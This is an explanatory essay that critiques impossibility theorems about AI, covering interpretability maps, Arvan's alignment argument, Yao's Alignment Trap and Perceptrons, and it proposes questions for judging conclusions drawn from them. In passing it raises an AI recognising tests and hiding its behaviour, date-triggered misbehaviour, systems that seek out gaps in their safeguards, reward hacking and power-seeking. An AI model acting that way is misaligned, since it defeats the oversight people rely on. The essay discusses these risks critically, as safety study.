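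One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively for circuits, which are parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own. They found 85 circuits. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that fit the units' activity, finding an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

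Some of these explanations propose different algorithms, and others put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

As networks learned more functions at once, up to four, the number of explanations for each function fell, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which learn many tasks, are less ambiguous, but the effect levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in their experiments, and they doubt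 that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### An earlier theorem on hidden factors

Researchers had met a similar problem when training programs to find "disentangled" representations, in which separate numbers describe separate factors behind the data, such as an object's size and shade. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that finding such representations from unlabelled data is impossible without inductive biases on both the models and the data.

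Suppose size and shade vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Now describe each image by two other numbers instead:

u = (size + shade)/√2 and v = (size − shade)/√2

The quantities u and v also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. A program that generates images from them can produce exactly the same images with the same frequencies, so looking at more images will never show which description is disentangled.

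The program can reject u and v if it also receives pairs of images that differ in just one factor, because a change in size alone alters both u and v. Later theorems restore identifiability by adding data or assumptions of this kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks may likewise become unique only under strong constraints, which might not be realistic.

### Restricting the map

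Sutter and colleagues conclude from the theorem on alignment maps that causal abstraction is uninformative without assumptions about how networks store information, and that researchers have to choose those assumptions case by case. The theorem would show that interpretability explains nothing only if researchers had to accept every map, however contrived, and Sutter and colleagues don't claim this.

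The most common assumption is linearity, which allows only maps such as rotations. Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support it. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely, so it can help tell a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument for linearity, and the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

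Critics can reply that every restriction needs its own justification. Requiring linearity makes the search easier, but a network need not store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, which a linear search could miss.

A linear map can also find steps that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose internal state has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can link these directions. Swapping in a feminine subject then makes a plural verb more likely, as if the model followed a rule that men take "is" and women take "are", which no competent English speaker follows. *Parasite Features* reports such a map for a real language model, using a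 rotation with only a little extra flexibility.

They found a less obvious case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. A map of the same type appeared to locate the carried 1, and swapping it usually changed the answer by ten, as it would in the school method. But removing the two directions involved only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The same technique could also make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten. The model probably doesn't use these directions to carry, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

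So the critics are right that linearity alone doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. But the same experiments show that researchers can expose a false explanation with further tests, in this case by removing the supposed step and trying to make it do something absurd.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is very contrived, but they deny that every such map is a good explanation. In their view, a good explanation of a system's abilities should help predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

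By this standard, the map for the Juana and Kristi sentences does badly. It worked on new sentences when the names were familiar, but its accuracy was low when the names weren't in its training data. If it had captured a general method for choosing the right person, the names shouldn't have mattered.

Geiger and colleagues cite other mappings that have done better. Researchers used linear maps to locate steps inside language models, then used what they found to predict whether the models would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question. One task was to judge whether a price lies between two others, and a new version might use a different currency. An explanation that predicts such results is informative even if it isn't the only one.

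Critics can also ask researchers to justify their choice of new cases. A map that works for new names might still fail for sentences with three people. Explanations in every science have this limitation, and researchers can reduce it by testing more varied cases.

Several explanations can also be useful at once. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and an engineer who only wants to predict a network's answers can choose between explanations the same way. The choice matters more if the engineer wants to repair a fault and two explanations locate it in different units, but the engineer can then try both repairs and see which works without causing new errors.

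### Arvan's "fool's errand"

In January 2025, the philosopher Marcus Arvan wrote in Scientific American (*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*) that his peer-reviewed paper shows that AI alignment is "a fool's errand". The paper's title applies the phrase to interpretability too, and Arvan presents his argument as a proof. He argues that, whatever finite amount of data we have about a language model, the model could be misaligned in infinitely many ways that would show only when it is too late to prevent the harm.

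This non-uniqueness differs from the kind in the theorem by Sutter and colleagues. The two accounts of the ticket machine predict the same display for every deposit and differ only on how the machine produces it. If two explanations of an AI system predict all the same behavior, they also predict the same harms. Arvan's rival possibilities match on the past but differ on the future, and that difference matters far more for safety.

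Arvan is right that finite tests can't rule out all of these possibilities. But they also can't rule out that a pocket calculator will start giving wrong answers next January, and most people would still say they can reliably predict what it will do. To conclude that alignment is impossible, Arvan needs the further premise that the bad possibilities are too probable to ignore, and their number doesn't establish this. Infinitely many possibilities with probabilities of 1/2,000, 1/4,000, 1/8,000 and so on have a total probability of only 1 in 1,000. If every possible future behaviour were equally probable, nobody could learn anything from evidence, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

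Like Agarwal's argument about finite tests, this one has less force if researchers can look inside the system. A language model can change its behaviour on a certain date only if something in its input indicates the date and its weights respond to that signal. Nobody can yet read the weights of a large model thoroughly enough to rule out such a response, so Arvan's supporters can fairly reply that researchers have to rely on experiments. But how much those experiments can establish depends on how good the methods are, which a proof about finite data doesn't settle.

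The comparison with a calculator is weak in one respect because, unlike a calculator, a capable AI system might recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do. This makes some of Arvan's possibilities much more plausible for AI than for calculators. However, the evidence for this risk comes from how AI systems are trained and how they behave, and the risk would be just as worrying if only a few possibilities fitted the data.

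## The cases compared, and criteria for judging a conclusion drawn from a theorem

The table lists the one or two main theorems from each of the nine cases. The last column shows whether anyone has supplied good evidence for the missing premise.

| Theorem and key assumption | Reading | Missing bridge premise | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free lunch: every labelling counts equally | General intelligence is impossible | Real problems come in a roughly even mix | No, and real data suggest the opposite |
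| Ingenia: the method must cope with every distribution that is easy to sample | Nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data | Human behaviour is among the hard cases | No |
| Unidentifiable preferences: the observer has only behaviour | Human values are unlearnable | The observer may assume nothing about how people choose | No, people make such assumptions all the time |
| Hackable proxies: policies can change gradually | Every imperfect proxy ends in reward hacking | Training ends at a much worse policy than one it started from or passed | For some tasks, by experiment |
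| Power-seeking: the count treats reward functions symmetrically | Advanced AI will seek power | Training selects goals in a similarly even way | Only under simplifying assumptions |
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem: one checker must judge every program | Nobody can contain or verify advanced AI | Containment requires judging arbitrary programs in advance | Not for restricted systems; open for general agents |
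| Hallucination, diagonal proof: the facts are chosen to defeat the model | Users will always meet hallucinations | The questions it gets wrong come up often | No |
| Hallucination, counting proof: the model is calibrated | Every language model must hallucinate | The model may not say "I don't know" | No |
| Turing completeness: unlimited passes | Language models can do anything | Real systems have the resources, and training finds the weights | No |
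| TC⁰ limit: one pass, long inputs | Language models cannot reason | They have to do all their reasoning in one pass | No |
| Path kernel: a sum over training examples gives the output | Deep learning only memorises and matches | Such a sum preserves the individual examples | No |
| Decision trees: the outputs are identical | Neural networks are not black boxes | People can understand a tree of any size | Only for small networks |
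| Alignment maps: any translation is allowed | Interpretability explains nothing | Researchers have to accept every translation | No |

A conclusion drawn from a theorem is unproved if the argument for it lacks a premise, but it may still be true. For example, advanced AI systems may well seek power, even though counting reward functions doesn't show that they will.

### Seven gaps

Some readings go wrong by averaging over problems that nobody encounters. The no-free-lunch theorems give patternless labellings the same weight as all others, and the power-seeking theorems give no special weight to the goals that developers train for. Arvan's argument about misaligned models has a similar weakness, because it relies on the number of bad possibilities, not their probability.

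Readers also often mistake the worst case for the typical case. For example, they see an NP-hardness proof, which shows that some problems in a class are hard, and assume that the problem they care about is one of them.

The third gap comes from reading "some input" as "most inputs". Even if a chatbot is wrong on infinitely many questions, they may all be questions that nobody will ever ask.

The argument that human values are unlearnable has a gap because it covers only observers who see behaviour alone, and real observers have other evidence too. The same gap appears when someone applies a limit on testing to a verifier that can also read the code.

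A redefined word can make a theorem sound more alarming, or more reassuring, than it is. "Hallucination", for example, has meant any departure from a list of correct answers, and also excess confidence in a true statement. "Interpretable" has described trees with 10³⁰ leaves.

Other theorems describe an idealised optimiser. Training seldom produces an optimal policy, and it may stop before a flawed proxy does any harm.

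The last gap comes from treating equality in one respect as equality in all respects. A neural network and a decision tree with the same outputs can differ in size and in how easy they are to understand. A person's choices may fit a utility function that the person has never tried to maximise.

### Questions to ask

The first thing to check is the theorem itself, including whether one of its assumptions already contains the conclusion. Dardashti recounts that Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann's proof about hidden variables assumed, without justification, something equivalent to what he wanted to prove. The two physicists who called the proof "rather decisive" in 1963 did not know of her objection.

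If the theorem is correct, five questions help to judge a conclusion that someone draws from it:

- Which assumption does the real system break? A language model that writes out its steps does not work in a single pass, so the single-pass limit does not apply to it.
- Does a small change of assumption reverse the result? Dr. Ingenia's hard cases become easy with a little more memory. If a result is this fragile, the conclusion needs a strong argument for that particular assumption.
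- Does the argument prove too much? One can replace "AI" with "people" or "a calculator" and see whether the argument still goes through. If it also shows that humans cannot learn, or that nobody can check any software, then something is wrong with it. Guerzhoy did this to the Ingenia proof with a collection of photographs.
- Is the formal term the ordinary one? Substituting the definition for the word often makes the conclusion much less surprising.
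- Is there independent evidence for the conclusion? Developers have good reason to expect reward hacking because they have seen it happen, and they would have that reason without any theorem.

### "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility", each meant to show on its own that nobody can align highly capable AI. Several of the proofs contain errors.

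One pillar is the claim that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so that finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. The proof gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with its weights. If a network's margin is above the required level, a small enough change in the weights will keep it there. Each such network is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks with nonzero volume. For example, if a network with a single weight w sets a boiler to w × x degrees, where x is between 0 and 1 and the limit is 60, every w from 0 to 60 is safe.

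Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold. The paper presents this as support for the zero-volume result, but at that rate someone picking at random would find a safe policy after about 270 tries on average.

Another theorem is supposed to extend such results from perfect safety to any tolerated error rate. Its proof in effect treats every policy that fails on at most 2 per cent of inputs as one that fails on at most 1 per cent, when only the converse is true. With a tolerance of 100 per cent, every policy qualifies, so the theorem would imply that the set of all policies has zero volume.

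Yao uses two axioms to show that training never reaches a safe policy. The first is that the safe policies form a thin set, and the second is that training paths starting outside a thin set never enter it. Together, these are nearly the whole conclusion. The second axiom also doesn't account for the direction of training. A process with a direction can reach a thin set, as a ball does when it rolls to the single point at the bottom of a bowl.

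According to another theorem, for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. This is false as stated, because one technique is to replace the policy with a program that always gives a harmless default answer, and no policy defeats that. The program may be useless, but the theorem doesn't require a technique to produce a useful one.

The argument about computing time is better. Checking that a program is safe on every input is hard in the worst case, if P ≠ NP. But Yao claims that this result also covers the error rates society will demand, such as one in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system. For inputs of m bits, the proof covers only tolerances below 1 in 2^m, which is the share of a single input. At 30 bits this is less than one in a billion, and each additional bit halves it. More complex inputs therefore put the demanded error rate further outside the theorem's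 scope. Random tests can estimate an error rate of one in a billion, although they would take billions of runs.

Other parts of the paper would rule out things we know are possible. Its central argument is that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but making a system safe would require examples drawn from a complete set of rules. By this argument, no child could learn to speak and no network could learn to recognise a cat, because nobody has complete rules for these either. Learners manage with incomplete examples because they have an inductive bias. The paper also calculates that safe policies are extremely rare if only one of all possible functions is safe. But a rare function can be easy to write. A beginner can program a test for whether an eight-bit number is even, although only one in 2²⁵⁶ possible functions gives the right answer for every number.

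The pillar about rare disasters assumes that a system learns only from real events. Such a system needs about a million observations to see a one-in-a-million disaster. Pilots, however, practise for engine failures in simulators, so they don't have to experience a real one first.

Some of the paper's concerns don't depend on these proofs. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a second and one in a billion is catastrophic, it will cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days on average. Yao also defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that a capable system might search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, or behave well only while people are testing it. These are good reasons to demand strong evidence of safety, but they don't show that nobody can provide it.

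### Kinks counted as catastrophes

Yao's later preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims that every useful network is full of "catastrophic" points. Its main theorem and its argument against debate both infer what each useful network does from what a family of networks can represent. The paper gives a bound on how much of the input space is "(ε, δ)-safe", but never defines the term.

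In the calculations for ReLU networks, an input counts as catastrophic if it lies close to a point where a unit switches on or off. The slope of the output changes at such a point but the output doesn't jump, so most people would not call this a catastrophe. A 20 per cent tax on income above 10,000 euros has the same kind of kink, and someone who earns 10,001 euros pays 20 cents.

The numbers are wrong even with this definition. In a single layer of 100 ReLUs whose two inputs range over a disc of radius 1, the units switch along at most 100 straight lines, and strips reaching 0.001 to each side of these lines cover at most 13 per cent of the disc. The paper's formula for large networks, applied to this one, gives a share of almost exactly 100 per cent. It also gives a larger share for narrower strips.

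The preprint uses the formula to calculate that a safe network can have at most about 0.00003 parameters. Every network has at least one, so even a network with a single weight that always outputs zero counts as unsafe. Because every network fails this test, it can't be used to distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

According to the preprint, networks are useful in practice, and random inputs are unlikely to trigger the failures, but attackers can easily find inputs that do. This weaker claim has independent support, since researchers have found many adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network go badly wrong. Developers should take this seriously when their systems face attackers, but it doesn't follow that all useful networks are uncontrollable.

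### *Perceptrons* with hindsight

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines that decide by adding up weighted evidence. One of their examples is a seesaw with its pivot at 4 and pebbles placed at positions numbered 1 to 7. Each pebble gets a weight equal to its position minus 4, and the seesaw tips to the right if the weights add up to more than zero. A perceptron that recognises shapes also adds up weighted evidence, but its evidence comes from many simple detectors, and it can learn by adjusting the weights.

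Minsky and Papert proved that if each detector covers only a small area, no choice of weights lets a perceptron detect whether all parts of a drawing are connected. For example, a drawing might have three long horizontal bars, one above another, with a short link at each end joining the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is disconnected. If one goes up and the other down, all three bars are connected. If both go down, the top bar is disconnected.

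Suppose the perceptron outputs "connected" when its total is above zero, and the total is −1 when both links are up. Moving either link down alone must raise the total above zero. Say the left link adds 3 and the right link adds 2. No detector covers both ends, so moving both links down adds 5 and brings the total to 4. The perceptron then outputs "connected" although the top bar is loose. Any other weights that give the right output in the first three cases also fail in this one.

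Some properties that seem as hard to detect as connectedness are easy for a perceptron. It can check whether a shape has any dents using detectors that each look at three points. Connectedness remains impractical even if the detectors may look at points anywhere in the drawing. On a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges meet, some detectors would each have to look at many hundreds of cells.

Minsky and Papert's theorems did not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, they reported their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", but said that explaining or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem. They also thought someone might discover a powerful theorem about learning in such networks.

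Many readers did not distinguish the conjecture from the proof. According to a university course text, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the theorems were correct, but readers' interpretation of them led researchers to abandon neural networks almost completely for more than a decade. Papert (1988) later wrote that people had read the book as proof that the approach was dead, when it had shown "something much less". He also called one of the book's suggestions misleading. In the 1980s, researchers showed that back-propagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error, could train networks with several layers. Today's language models are networks of this kind. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the "sterile" remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. This is harsh, because Minsky and Papert had labelled the judgment as intuition and invited others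 to test it.

The first two questions would have helped a reader in 1969. A network with more layers breaks the assumption that the detectors feed directly into a single sum, and nobody had shown that the limits still held without that assumption. The question about proving too much also leads to the right conclusion. People can see whether a simple drawing is connected, even though each known receptor cell responds to only a small area. Minsky and Papert correctly inferred that animals must do more than add up the signals from such cells.

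Asking about independent evidence could have misled the same reader. Minsky and Papert reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons and related machines, with generally disappointing results, and that larger machines and longer runs usually didn't help much. These results came from the machines and training methods of the time, and were a poor guide to later ones. The reader could therefore have used the criteria to see that the theorems didn't rule out many-layered networks, but not to predict that these networks would work.

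They also argued that a machine can learn significant things at a significant rate only if it starts with significant structure. This claim has held up well, and it is close to what the no-free-lunch theorems imply about inductive bias.

### Theorems dismissed too easily

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a theorem because it idealises, which all theorems about real systems do to some extent. It matters more whether the idealisation makes the task easier or harder. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows everything a person would ever do. Real observers know less, so if this observer can't separate people's aims from their mistakes from behaviour alone, real observers can't either. An impossibility result is less likely to apply to real systems if its assumptions make the task harder than it really is, as when Dr. Ingenia's method has to cope with distributions that no human would produce.

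The reverse is true of possibility results. Assuming unlimited precision and time makes it easier to prove that transformers can simulate any program, so real models, which have neither, may be unable to do this.

The halting problem can in principle be solved for real computers, because their memory is finite. One could run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. But a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 64 billion possible states, so this could take far longer than the age of the universe. Some people also dismiss the halting problem because memory is finite. Their objection is technically correct, but it doesn't give anyone a practical way to check programs.

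Dismissing Minsky and Papert's theorems would have been a mistake too. A larger perceptron whose detectors still each covered only a small part of the drawing would never have learned to recognise whether a drawing was connected, however long its builders trained it. They needed a different kind of machine, and they could learn this from the theorem without running any experiments.

### Choosing what to give up

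Dardashti describes a no-go result in physics as a contradiction between a goal and the physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, and the framework in which the result is proved. The result shows that at least one of these must be given up, but not which one. Two physicists who pursue the same goal for different reasons may therefore draw different conclusions from the same theorem.

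In 1981, for example, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists can't simulate a certain class of particles, including neutrinos, on a lattice (a grid of points that stands in for continuous space). Physicists wanted such simulations to make difficult calculations possible, and they later got around the theorem by giving the lattice an extra dimension. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", because researchers can use them to see which alternatives to explore.

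Theorems about learning systems can do the same for proposals to make AI safe. Anyone who claims to have a method for containing AI systems should be able to say how it avoids the halting problem, for example by rejecting some safe programs. Someone who promises a chatbot that never hallucinates should be able to say which questions it will decline to answer. A method for learning human values has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want, and its designers should state this assumption so that others can criticise it. If designers can't say which of a theorem's assumptions their method gives up, they have probably overlooked a problem.

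Exploring the alternatives can also strengthen a theorem. In 1964, William McGlinn proved that the symmetries of space and time could not merge with the internal symmetries of particles, under assumptions that other physicists found too strict. A year later, Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh dropped the strictest one. He found that the two could then merge mathematically but argued that every such case was physically unreasonable, which seemed to make the obstacle more serious. Supersymmetry eventually avoided this obstacle by changing the mathematical structure. Nobody has found a comparable way around the halting problem. Mathematicians have defined computation in many ways since the 1930s, and every definition that describes something people could build has led to the same limit.
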